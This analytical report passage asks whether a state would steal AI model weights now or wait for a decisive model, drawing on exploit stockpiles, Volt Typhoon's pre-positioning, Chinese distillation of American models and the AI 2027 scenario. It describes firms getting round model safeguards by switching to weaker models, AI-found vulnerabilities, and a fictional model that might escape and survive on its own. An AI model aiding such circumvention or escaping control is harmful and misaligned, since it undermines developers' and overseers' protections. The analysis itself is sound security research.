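How long an exploit stays usable may also depend on where the state got it. Nine of BUSBY's 207 exploits came from outside sellers. Seven of those died after public disclosure, at an average age of just 1.4 years, though seven cases can't establish much. A buyer can't be sure that the seller hasn't sold the same flaw to someone else, and Smeets warns in *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that this encourages "use it or lose it" behaviour. An attacker that plans to wait would therefore do better to find its own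 flaws.

### EternalBlue and the Exchange attacks

EternalBlue, the best-known stockpiled exploit, lasted for years. It used a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network, and former officials said the US National Security Agency had it for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry worm used it to spread through hundreds of thousands of computers, many of whose owners had not installed the patch.

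The agency lost EternalBlue through a leak. Leaks can destroy much of a stockpile at once, and neither rediscovery study measures that risk. Herr and colleagues noted that outsiders had found only one of five serious flaws in the leak before it happened, though they warned against reading much into so small a sample.

The agency had used EternalBlue to gather intelligence throughout those years rather than saving it for one major operation, and apparently no victim worked out how it was getting in. Exploit developers told RAND that they did not believe any customer's use of an exploit had led to its discovery, although they seldom knew how customers used them. Hall and Rowe explain in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that an exploit can keep working after it is used, because the victim has to notice the attack, work out which flaw it relied on, and then make and install a repair.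 If a state could steal models this stealthily, it would have more reason to steal early ones as well as the decisive one.

In January 2021, by contrast, a group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state was using four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, against selected targets. A security researcher reported two of the same flaws to Microsoft that month. In late February, before Microsoft had released a fix, several other groups began using them. After the fix came out on 2 March, attackers rushed to break into as many servers as they could before the owners installed it, and they reached tens of thousands of organisations.

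It is still not publicly known how the other groups learned of the flaws before the repair. Their hurry makes sense, because once attackers expect a repair, persistence is close to zero and they gain nothing by waiting. The intruders also left hidden access on many servers, which the repair did not remove. A state can get around a flaw's short lifetime in the same way, by using the flaw early and quietly to gain a foothold, then keeping the foothold until it is needed. Some footholds don't depend on secret flaws, as Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure shows.

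### What AI-driven discovery does to a stockpile

Both 2017 studies describe a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. In 2026, AI models began to find them in far larger numbers. Microsoft had fixed 2,760 flaws by September, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes More Than 100 Critical Vulnerabilities in September Patch Tuesday* (2026). The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) links the surge to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

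If AI searches found flaws at random from the same pool that attackers use, doubling the discoveries would double the risk to each secret flaw. RAND's average persistence of 0.87 would fall to 0.75, and the chance that a four-flaw attack survived two years would fall from 31% to 10%. But the new discoveries may not come from the same pool. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) lists only two of the 974 flaws Microsoft fixed in September as known to be in use by attackers.

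The most careful evidence concerns Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The American firms' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', and the American firms repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the American firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and this share fell by about two thirds afterward.

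Attackers' stockpiles may be intact despite that fall. The number of exploited flaws did not change while disclosures more than doubled, so the share exploited had to fall by more than half. Mosk interprets the fall as a sign that the model helped defenders find flaws that attackers had not yet found. If so, those flaws were not in anyone's stockpile. Defenders may also have repaired some flaws that a state was saving, but a flaw that a state held and never used would look the same in the data as one that only defenders had found.

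The same result is weak evidence against a rush to use stockpiled exploits. States that feared losing their exploits to repairs had good reason to use them first, and a large rush should have raised the number of exploited flaws. But the public record includes only detected attacks, so a rush could have gone unnoticed. A few months is also too short a period to learn much about exploits that typically last for years.

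Experiments on rediscovery suggest that AI threatens some secret flaws much more than others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could find real flaws that AI systems had already found, when given the files containing them. With some context about the software, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. Most could be found with repeated attempts, and using several models helped because they missed different flaws. Models found harder flaws less often. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Mythos, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Both tests were easier than a real search because the models were given the right file to examine.

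A stockpile may therefore lose its shallow flaws quickly and keep the deep ones until a better model appears. A flaw that has survived every public model may be safe for months, then be at serious risk in the week a stronger one is first used to search for flaws. RAND's smooth survival curve and the yearly rates in the table above would be poor guides to such uneven losses.

AI also helps attackers replace the flaws they lose. RAND estimated that in 2017 the labour for one exploit cost about $30,000, based on a month to find a flaw and a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on finding new flaws in the core of Windows, and the cheapest, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found them for $11 each. The two costs are not directly comparable, since most flaws are not useful to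 an attacker and turning one into a reliable exploit takes further work. Still, a state that can search this cheaply has less need for any one flaw to last. It can rely more on its ability to find new ones, which could persist for years even as individual flaws stop being usable.

How quickly a state can find replacement flaws depends on the models it can use. The best model in the Windows test found 116 different flaws, while the three models with freely downloadable weights found between 13 and 19 each. A state without access to the best American models would find replacements more slowly than American firms could search for flaws, unless it secretly had stronger models of its own. Finding replacements also takes time, so a state that wants to copy a model within days of its completion needs a working attack ready beforehand.

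Software flaws stay usable longer when repairs are slow. According to Mosk, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month of the Glasswing launch, most of them not yet disclosed. An attacker who already has such a flaw can keep using it until the maker repairs it, and after that against anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes official advice that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that known flaws and slow repairs remain central to most break-ins at companies, and that AI may help defenders most by speeding up repair. How long a flaw helps a state steal model weights depends on how quickly the targeted AI developer installs updates,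 and averages across all companies may be a poor guide to that.

Unlike ordinary targets, the developer also has its new model before anyone else and can use it to search its own systems for flaws. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms had already nearly doubled in March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced the project. The decisive model may be the best tool for finding the flaws a state has saved to steal it. The state would have to strike before the developer finished searching and installed the repairs, which could take weeks or longer for flaws in other companies' software.

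## Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure

Hackers can keep their access to a network even after the flaw they used to enter it is fixed. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government attributes to China, is the best-documented case of a state apparently keeping such access for a later crisis. The group has broken into American utilities, telecoms companies and transport operators, apparently so that it can sabotage them in a later conflict. Gaining access in peacetime for use in a later conflict is called pre-positioning. The case is good evidence on whether a state can hold access for years, but weaker evidence on whether it would hold back from stealing AI models.

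### What American agencies found

Microsoft publicly described Volt Typhoon in May 2023. Bamber and Shelley (2026) note in *Major Cyber Incident* that the company had only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

American agencies were more certain nine months later. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2024), issued a joint advisory with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The American agencies had confirmed intrusions at multiple organisations on the American mainland and in territories including Guam, a Pacific island that matters to the US Navy. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water.

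The agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment, such as the controls for power and water. Its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. Once inside, the hackers did little besides study the network and steal login details. They returned to the same victims, often over several years, to check that their access still worked.

Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out the effort of maintaining access. At one victim, Volt Typhoon stole fresh login details twice in nine months. Each visit takes staff time and gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion.

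The agencies also saw signs that some footholds had lasted at least five years. Those intrusions must have begun by early 2019, more than two years before Bamber and Shelley say the campaign started. But most footholds could still have been lost much sooner. If a group held 200 footholds and lost half of them every year, about six would still be working after five years.

The agencies inferred the group's aim from its behaviour. They described preparations for sabotage but no actual sabotage, so there is no public test of whether the access would work in a war.

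### Ten months inside a Massachusetts utility

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serve two towns about 30 miles northwest of Boston. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* dates the intrusion there to February 2023. The FBI called the utility's assistant general manager, David Ketchen, on a Friday shortly before Thanksgiving that year to warn him of a suspected break-in. Agents from the FBI and CISA arrived the following Monday.

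The hackers got in through a year-old firewall flaw, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, so they apparently didn't need a zero-day. MITRE, an American research organisation, says the separation between the utility's networks kept them out of the one that controls physical equipment. They may have come close to reaching it. Dragos, the industrial security firm that helped the utility, reports in *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* that it found the hackers at work near the control systems, and lists the mixing of office and control traffic among the utility's earlier weaknesses.

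Dragos and the utility removed the intruders, and the utility then changed the layout of its network so that what the hackers had learned would no longer help them. The hackers were looking for operating procedures and the physical layout of the grid, which would help someone decide where to attack. They took no sensitive customer data. Their interest in the grid complicates the agencies' description of a group that takes almost nothing, although obtaining plans of a grid is arguably part of preparing to sabotage it.

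This foothold ended after a warning from outside the utility. An intruder that behaves carefully at one victim can still lose its access there because investigators have learned about the group elsewhere. A group that gains and maintains its footholds by the same methods is therefore likely to lose them together, much as a single leak can make a whole stockpile of exploits useless.

### Whether the campaign failed

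In July 2025 Kristina Walter, director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a conference in New York that the hackers had "really failed". The Record's *NSA* quotes her as saying that they had wanted to stay in domestic networks quietly for a very long time, and "were not successful in that campaign". Government agencies and private firms had worked out how the group operated and taught others to look for it. After the 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners reported finding the group in their systems. Brett Leatherman of the FBI added that publicity had forced the hackers to pull back and abandon methods that had worked before.

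Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, gave a very different account in February 2026. He told reporters that the group was "still very active" and still embedding itself in American infrastructure, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. He said "we will never find" some of the compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries. He thought several of the largest electricity companies could detect and remove the group, but many water utilities would never be able to. Dragos had also identified a second group that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon.

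Both speakers had an interest in their claims, since Walter was describing her own agency's work and Lee's company sells the kind of monitoring he said utilities lacked. Neither gave a count that anyone could check. Walter gave no details of how the agencies had found the intruders, and nobody can directly test Lee's claim about sites that will never be found. His reason is plausible, though, because a utility that can't search its own network won't discover who is in it.

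Later evidence fits Lee's account of a group that remains active. Bloomberg Law's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports an April warning from CISA and agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups were using networks of hijacked home and office devices to spy and steal data. *Silent Train* (2026), published in October by Black Lotus Labs, the research group at the telecoms company Lumen, describes three years of tracking one such network, during which the researchers notified hundreds of victims. Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets.

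American authorities had disrupted the group's earlier network around the turn of 2024. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, presents the new network as a response to that disruption, but Black Lotus Labs first saw it in steady use in November 2023, shortly before the disruption began. The group seems to have had a replacement ready before it lost the original.

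*Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) explains that with the new network, the hackers also began making shorter visits, often staying inside a victim's systems for only hours or minutes and then removing the traces. Sessions averaged about four hours, according to Michael Horka of Black Lotus Labs (quoted in Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). A group that works this way doesn't need to remain in a victim's network for five years if it can get back in when it wants to.

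Walter and Lee can therefore both be partly right. Investigators found many of the old footholds and ruined the methods behind them, so Volt Typhoon's original plan to stay hidden failed there. But the group kept its ability to break in, used it against new victims, and probably still has access at small utilities that nobody has searched. Horka warned that his team's findings were not a complete count, so nobody knows how much of the original access survived.

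A state that re-enters a network risks exposing the exploits it uses. Black Lotus Labs linked Volt Typhoon to at least four zero-days, and probably a fifth, mostly in systems that manage other machines. The group used those flaws in peacetime to gain and keep access, which exposed them to investigators. This is some evidence against the idea that a patient state saves its best exploits for the decisive day.

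### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China publicly denies any involvement. Its officials have usually blamed a criminal outfit or accused the United States of exaggerating, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. But at the meeting it describes, held in Geneva in December 2024 with officials of the outgoing Biden administration, the Chinese delegation linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

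The newspaper's sources declined to be named. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, stresses that the admission was not explicit. The Chinese remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", although most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek adds that the American officials concluded that China meant the attacks to scare the United States away from involvement in a conflict over Taiwan.

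If the American officials understood the remarks correctly, the remarks support the agencies' view that the access is for a crisis. They don't show that China planned the intrusions as a deterrent from the start. The group has worked hard to stay hidden, which would be odd if the intrusions were meant as a warning. China may have decided to use them as a deterrent only after the United States exposed them.

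### Planning for intruders who are already inside

On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme to help infrastructure operators keep essential services running during a conflict. The Washington Times (2026) describes it as partly a response to Volt Typhoon. CISA asks operators to assume that hackers will still have some access to their control systems when a crisis comes, and that internet access and outside suppliers may be unreliable. This assumption is closer to Lee's view than to Walter's.

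The programme has two main parts, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*. First, operators should be able to cut their control systems off from other networks and keep delivering services for weeks or months. Second, they should keep backups and practise restoring damaged systems or running them by hand. The law firm Crowell emphasises that CISA wants drills as well as written plans.

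Small operators may struggle to follow this advice. In September CISA ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators, a decision the head of an industry group blamed on "severe budget cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

An AI developer could adopt only part of this approach. A water company can use a backup to restore a damaged control system, but a backup can't make copied weights secret again. Cutting off outside networks could help if the developer did it before the theft, for example while a new model was still in internal use. The developer would have to judge in advance which model to protect this way.

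### How access for theft differs from access for sabotage

Hackers can stay hidden more easily in small utilities than in AI developers' networks. The United States has at least 150,000 separate water systems, and Axios' *China's attacks on U.S. infrastructure aren't going anywhere* (2024) points out that each operator would have to act on CISA's advice to keep Volt Typhoon out. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they have far more money for security. They also keep building data centres and replacing their machines, which may remove an intruder's access.

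Rebuilding helps less if the same management software controls both the old machines and the new ones. A developer could fill a new data centre with clean machines and then connect them to a management system that the intruder already controls. Black Lotus Labs found that Volt Typhoon has repeatedly targeted systems of this kind, and Zetter reports that it also targets firms that run other companies' IT.

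Where hackers have access matters as much as how long they have had it. The intrusions behind the 2024 advisory were mainly in office networks, and CISA described just one confirmed case in which the hackers had moved into a control system. At Littleton, they apparently did not reach one in ten months. Similarly, a state that had spent years in an AI developer's office network might still not be ready to copy the decisive model when it appeared.

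Volt Typhoon can also lose individual footholds and remain a threat, because it has so many. If each had an 80% chance of surviving a year, a group with 200 of them would still have about 65 after five years, enough to cause trouble in many places at once. A thief with one foothold at one developer would have only a one-in-three chance of keeping it that long, and access to another company would be a poor substitute if that company didn't have the decisive model. The same rate of survival therefore makes long-term access much less dependable for theft than for sabotage.

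A saboteur may need only a short time to act, and in a war it would hardly matter if the victim noticed immediately. A thief, however, has to transfer a large file, and might end up with nothing usable if the transfer is interrupted. Sending four terabytes in four hours, the average length of a Volt Typhoon session, would require a steady rate of more than two gigabits a second. Thefts of that size do happen, as Mercor lost that much data. But a developer can defend against theft by limiting and monitoring what leaves its network, which would do little to stop a saboteur from shutting off a pump.

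Exposure also harms a saboteur less than a thief. If the Americans in Geneva drew the right conclusion, China gained something even from footholds that investigators had found, because they suggested what might happen in a war over Taiwan. The threat weakens as utilities remove the intruders, but Washington can't be sure they have found every one. A thief discovered before copying the weights gains nothing. It therefore has to be more careful than Volt Typhoon, perhaps by visiting less often, which would make its access harder to maintain.

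The largest difference between Volt Typhoon and a state waiting to steal a decisive AI model is how each would know when to act. A war over Taiwan would be unmistakable, and Beijing might well choose the date, but no comparable event marks the arrival of a decisive model. Volt Typhoon's record therefore supports the premise that a state can hold access, at least across many targets, but provides little evidence about whether a state would recognise the right model in time.

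Waiting has also required little restraint from China. Shutting down an American water system in peacetime would gain it little and could provoke retaliation. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the ordinary stakes are close to zero or negative, so an attacker should wait even if its access is fragile. By contrast, a state that declines to steal a good AI model gives up something it could use immediately. When Volt Typhoon found things that were useful in peacetime, it took them. Horka told Zetter that his team had seen the group take documents about military operations, and he thought it was combining espionage with preparation for war.

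## Chinese companies' copying of American models by distillation

Chinese AI companies have copied one American model after another instead of waiting for the best one. They use distillation, training their own models on the American models' answers without obtaining the weights. Companies collecting answers face very different incentives from a spy service with hidden access, so their behaviour is only weak evidence that China would not wait to steal a decisive model.

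### What the American agencies alleged

The main official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. They considered distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

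The agencies wrote in their summary that the companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness", and in a later passage, "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither phrase means that Beijing ordered or paid for the copying, and "likely" means the agencies were not certain that it knew.

According to the advisory, the copying continued through several generations of models. Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and later used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Some of the advisory's dates are unreliable. The agencies placed DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

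Anthropic has published more precise figures for its own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) covers three companies, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
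| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No figure |

The figures suggest rapid growth, but they cover different periods and only the activity that Anthropic detected. Some of the exchanges also served other purposes. For example, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls that limit their supply of chips, so it has an interest in the copying appearing serious.

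### How China and the companies responded

China's Foreign Ministry rejected the allegations the next day, telling the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

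A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complained that the US advisory offered no evidence.

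The closest thing to a company's reply came in July from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Fable to develop Kimi K3. Xia pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who thought the accusation lacked evidence, some of whom pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

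Xia's argument shows that Moonshot did not build K3 from Fable alone, but it does not rule out a final round of training on Fable's answers, which could take much less time. Fable had also been available before 1 July, when customers regained access after the American government lifted export controls on it. However, Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's copying identifies Opus, an older line of Claude models, as the main source. There is therefore stronger evidence that Moonshot copied Claude than that it copied Fable in particular.

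### Why the companies had little reason to wait

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker waits to use its access if using it is likely to end it. Distillation carries little risk of losing access. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the companies' position as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that unofficial resellers in China offer access to Claude at discounts of up to 70% to 90%. It adds that the American government planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, then held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

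Getting caught has seldom stopped a company for long. When Anthropic banned one of the two main groups of accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to the other. In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that it had traced to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges made between 22 April and 5 June. Its later figure for May to July was 151 million. Unless Anthropic revised its earlier count, Alibaba made at least 122 million of those exchanges after 5 June.

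A company that copies one model by distillation can also copy the next. MiniMax was still collecting answers from Claude when Anthropic released a new version, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to that version. It could copy both models, while someone stealing weights might have to choose one.

The two-period rule from the mathematical model shows how strongly this favours acting at once. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of keeping its access for the next model if it holds back now, and an 85% chance if it doesn't. With the usual discount rate of 0.9, the next model would have to be worth about 22 times as much as the current one to justify holding back. These probabilities are only illustrative, but any small gap between them leads to a similar conclusion.

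Copying by one company can also reduce the others' access. Holding back would do little to preserve Moonshot's access, because Anthropic would still tighten its defences in response to Alibaba. States that want to steal weights could face the same problem. A Chinese intelligence service might leave a foothold in a developer's network unused for years, then lose it when the developer rebuilt its systems after catching Russian hackers.

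By November 2026 the American government and AI companies were both clamping down on practices that Chinese developers had long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks on distillation and new limits on using overseas data centres were delaying major releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

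It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the blocks on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, but only if it lost all its overseas computing power. In the same month, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described China's use of distillation as broadening.

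The crackdown doesn't mean the companies were wrong to copy early, since a company that had saved its access for a model released in late 2026 would have found that access harder to use. But the scale of the copying probably helped provoke the crackdown, so a government that could coordinate all the companies might have preferred less copying. If Beijing knew about the copying, it apparently let the companies continue.

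### What the copying reveals about a patient state

Moonshot has to release competitive models every few months or lose customers, whereas an intelligence service has no product to sell and can wait for years if its government lets it. In the mathematical model, a company discounts the future more heavily than an intelligence service does, so its impatience is weak evidence of how the service would behave.

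Distilling a model also carries different risks from stealing its weights. A company that distils a model uses a service open to the public, though in breach of its terms, and loses some accounts if the developer catches it. An intruder caught near the weights may lose a foothold that took years to build. The ease of replacing accounts therefore doesn't show how long such a foothold would last or whether it would survive a theft.

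A state could let its companies copy public models while its intelligence services saved their hidden access for stealing a better model. Beijing would have little reason to stop the copying to protect that access. The defences that Anthropic describes, such as identity checks and software that recognises suspicious requests, make it harder to collect Claude's answers, but they would not remove an intruder from the company's internal network. Beijing would have reason to let the companies continue with or without hidden access, so the copying is almost no evidence of whether it has that access.

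The copying provides some evidence about whether the companies already possessed stolen weights. If Alibaba had the weights of Claude Opus, it could have produced answers on its own chips instead of requesting them from Anthropic 151 million times. It probably didn't have them, although a company short of chips might buy answers cheaply even if it had the weights. An intelligence service could also have stolen a copy and kept it from the companies to protect its source. So the copying makes it less likely that China stole Claude and shared it widely, but not less likely that China stole Claude at all.

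### What stolen weights would add

A state gains less by stealing an American model's weights if its companies can get most of the model's capabilities through distillation. How much they can get this way is disputed. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit of a distillation campaign, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap reflects differences in chips and research as well as the limits of distillation.

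American officials have stressed those limits. Kratsios argued in an April memorandum that distilled models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also reports his prediction that the copies' abilities may not hold up as developers get better at blocking distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. That is too strong, because a company can combine what it copies with its own research, but distillation alone does tend to leave the copier behind.

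Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concern those subjects. The copy also lacks the original's safeguards, so a state doesn't need to steal weights to get a capable model that will not refuse its requests.

Anthropic's safeguards kept Z.ai from copying Fable's hacking skills, but not from getting similar abilities from another company's model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract these skills from Fable, then gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. GLM-5.3 still came close to the best American models on tests of hacking ability.

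Distillation doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't query. Anthropic reported no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. If a developer keeps its best model for its own researchers, a rival state can copy it only by stealing the weights. Banerjee thought a lagging country might most want to steal this kind of model.

The two-period rule can be extended to include distillation. Suppose that distilling the current model already gives a state a share d of what the stolen weights would be worth. Stealing them now then adds only the remaining share, 1 − d. If the next model is unreleased, so that only theft can provide it, waiting is better when:

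wg(P − S) > 1 − d

Without distillation, a state with a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.6 should steal now if the next model is worth three times as much as the current one, because the left-hand side is 0.81 and the right-hand side is 1. If distillation provides half the current model's value, the right-hand side falls to 0.5 and the state should wait. To justify waiting, the next model must then be worth 1.9 times as much as the current one, down from 3.7 times. If the next model will also be public and equally easy to distil, theft adds less in both periods and the original rule still applies.

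Distillation makes hidden access less valuable for stealing public models and gives a state more reason to save that access for an unreleased one. The state gives up less by waiting, because its companies can copy much of what current models offer. If the crackdown on distillation succeeds, the state will give up more by waiting, and stealing the weights of a model already on sale will become more attractive.

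## The decision to steal now or later in the AI 2027 scenario

If a state's companies can copy public models by distillation, the state has most to gain from stealing a model that its developer keeps in-house. China steals such a model in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

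The story is not evidence of what China would do, because the writers invented both the Chinese leaders' decision and its consequences. But it is a useful thought experiment, because they had to settle questions that a general argument about waiting leaves open, such as how the state learns which model to take and what the developer does afterwards. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on the AXRP podcast (*50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that they tried to get the most important points right, then filled in many details they knew were individually unlikely.

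### The choice in mid-2026

OpenBrain, a fictional company, is the leading American developer in the story. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. If China stole Agent-1's weights, it could speed up its own research by nearly as much. At this point OpenBrain can withstand only low-priority attacks (SL2 on RAND's scale), but it reaches SL3 by the middle of the year.

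China's best models trail OpenBrain's by about six months, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its leader has just decided to merge Chinese AI research into one national project. Chinese spies constantly steal research secrets from OpenBrain, but the weights are a much larger file on a well-guarded server. China's hackers think they could steal the weights with the spies' help, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leaders wonder whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. If they wait, OpenBrain's security may become too strong for them to breach.

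In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the hackers expect very low stealth, which favours waiting, and the leaders are unsure about persistence. Neither group discusses another reason to wait. OpenBrain has been selling access to Agent-1 since early 2026, so Chinese companies could already distil it.

AI 2027 gives no calculation for this choice, but other numbers in the scenario allow a rough one. Suppose China steals Agent-1 in July 2026 and gains half a month of extra research progress every month. By August 2027 it has gained 6.5 months. If it instead waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, which triples the speed of research, it gains two extra months every month, or 12 by August. If China can steal only once, waiting is better when it has more than a 54% chance of still being able to steal in February (6.5 divided by 12). This is the two-period rule with stealth at zero and no discounting.

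The answer depends on when the race ends and how good China's own models are. If only progress up to May 2027 matters, China has less time to benefit from Agent-2, and the chance has to be above 83% to justify waiting. If the race runs to August but China's own models match Agent-1 by February, the stolen copy of Agent-1 adds nothing from then on, and a 39% chance is enough to justify waiting until February. All three figures assume that China has the chips to make full use of what it steals.

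### The theft of Agent-2 and the response

In AI 2027, China holds off on stealing a model. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running AI experiments. The safety team finds that the model might be able to escape and survive on its own, so OpenBrain doesn't release it. The only people who know its full abilities are a small group at the company, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years.

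In AI 2027, China's spies largely solve the problem of recognising the right model. An outsider watching public releases would still have been looking at versions of Agent-1. Chinese leaders can also judge a model's importance by how much it speeds up AI research, since that is each model's main value in the story. A real model with that ability might not be decisive.

In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government. The Defense Department considers it a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, but the President decides against nationalising the company and only adds security requirements to its defence contract. Before these can help, Chinese leaders order the theft of Agent-2's weights. Early one morning a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company, but China gets the weights.

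Russia tries to steal Agent-2 at about the same time and fails. AI 2027 attributes the failure to Russia having waited too long and not having put its effort into infiltrating the right places. China had also waited, but unlike Russia it had spent years preparing inside the company, so the story supports waiting only for a state that already has good access.

In response, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the company at the centre of China's national project. The attacks do little damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections. Both countries also reposition forces around Taiwan. A real government deciding whether to steal would have to consider such retaliation, but in the mid-2026 passage the Chinese leaders consider only whether the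 theft would work and whether they could repeat it.

The stolen model is soon out of date. In March, while DeepCent is still working to run Agent-2 efficiently, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of it to develop Agent-3. By August, China's AI speeds up Chinese research tenfold, while OpenBrain's AI speeds up American research 25-fold. The theft has kept China within a few months of OpenBrain without putting it ahead, so by the scenario's numbers Agent-2 was worth stealing but not decisive.

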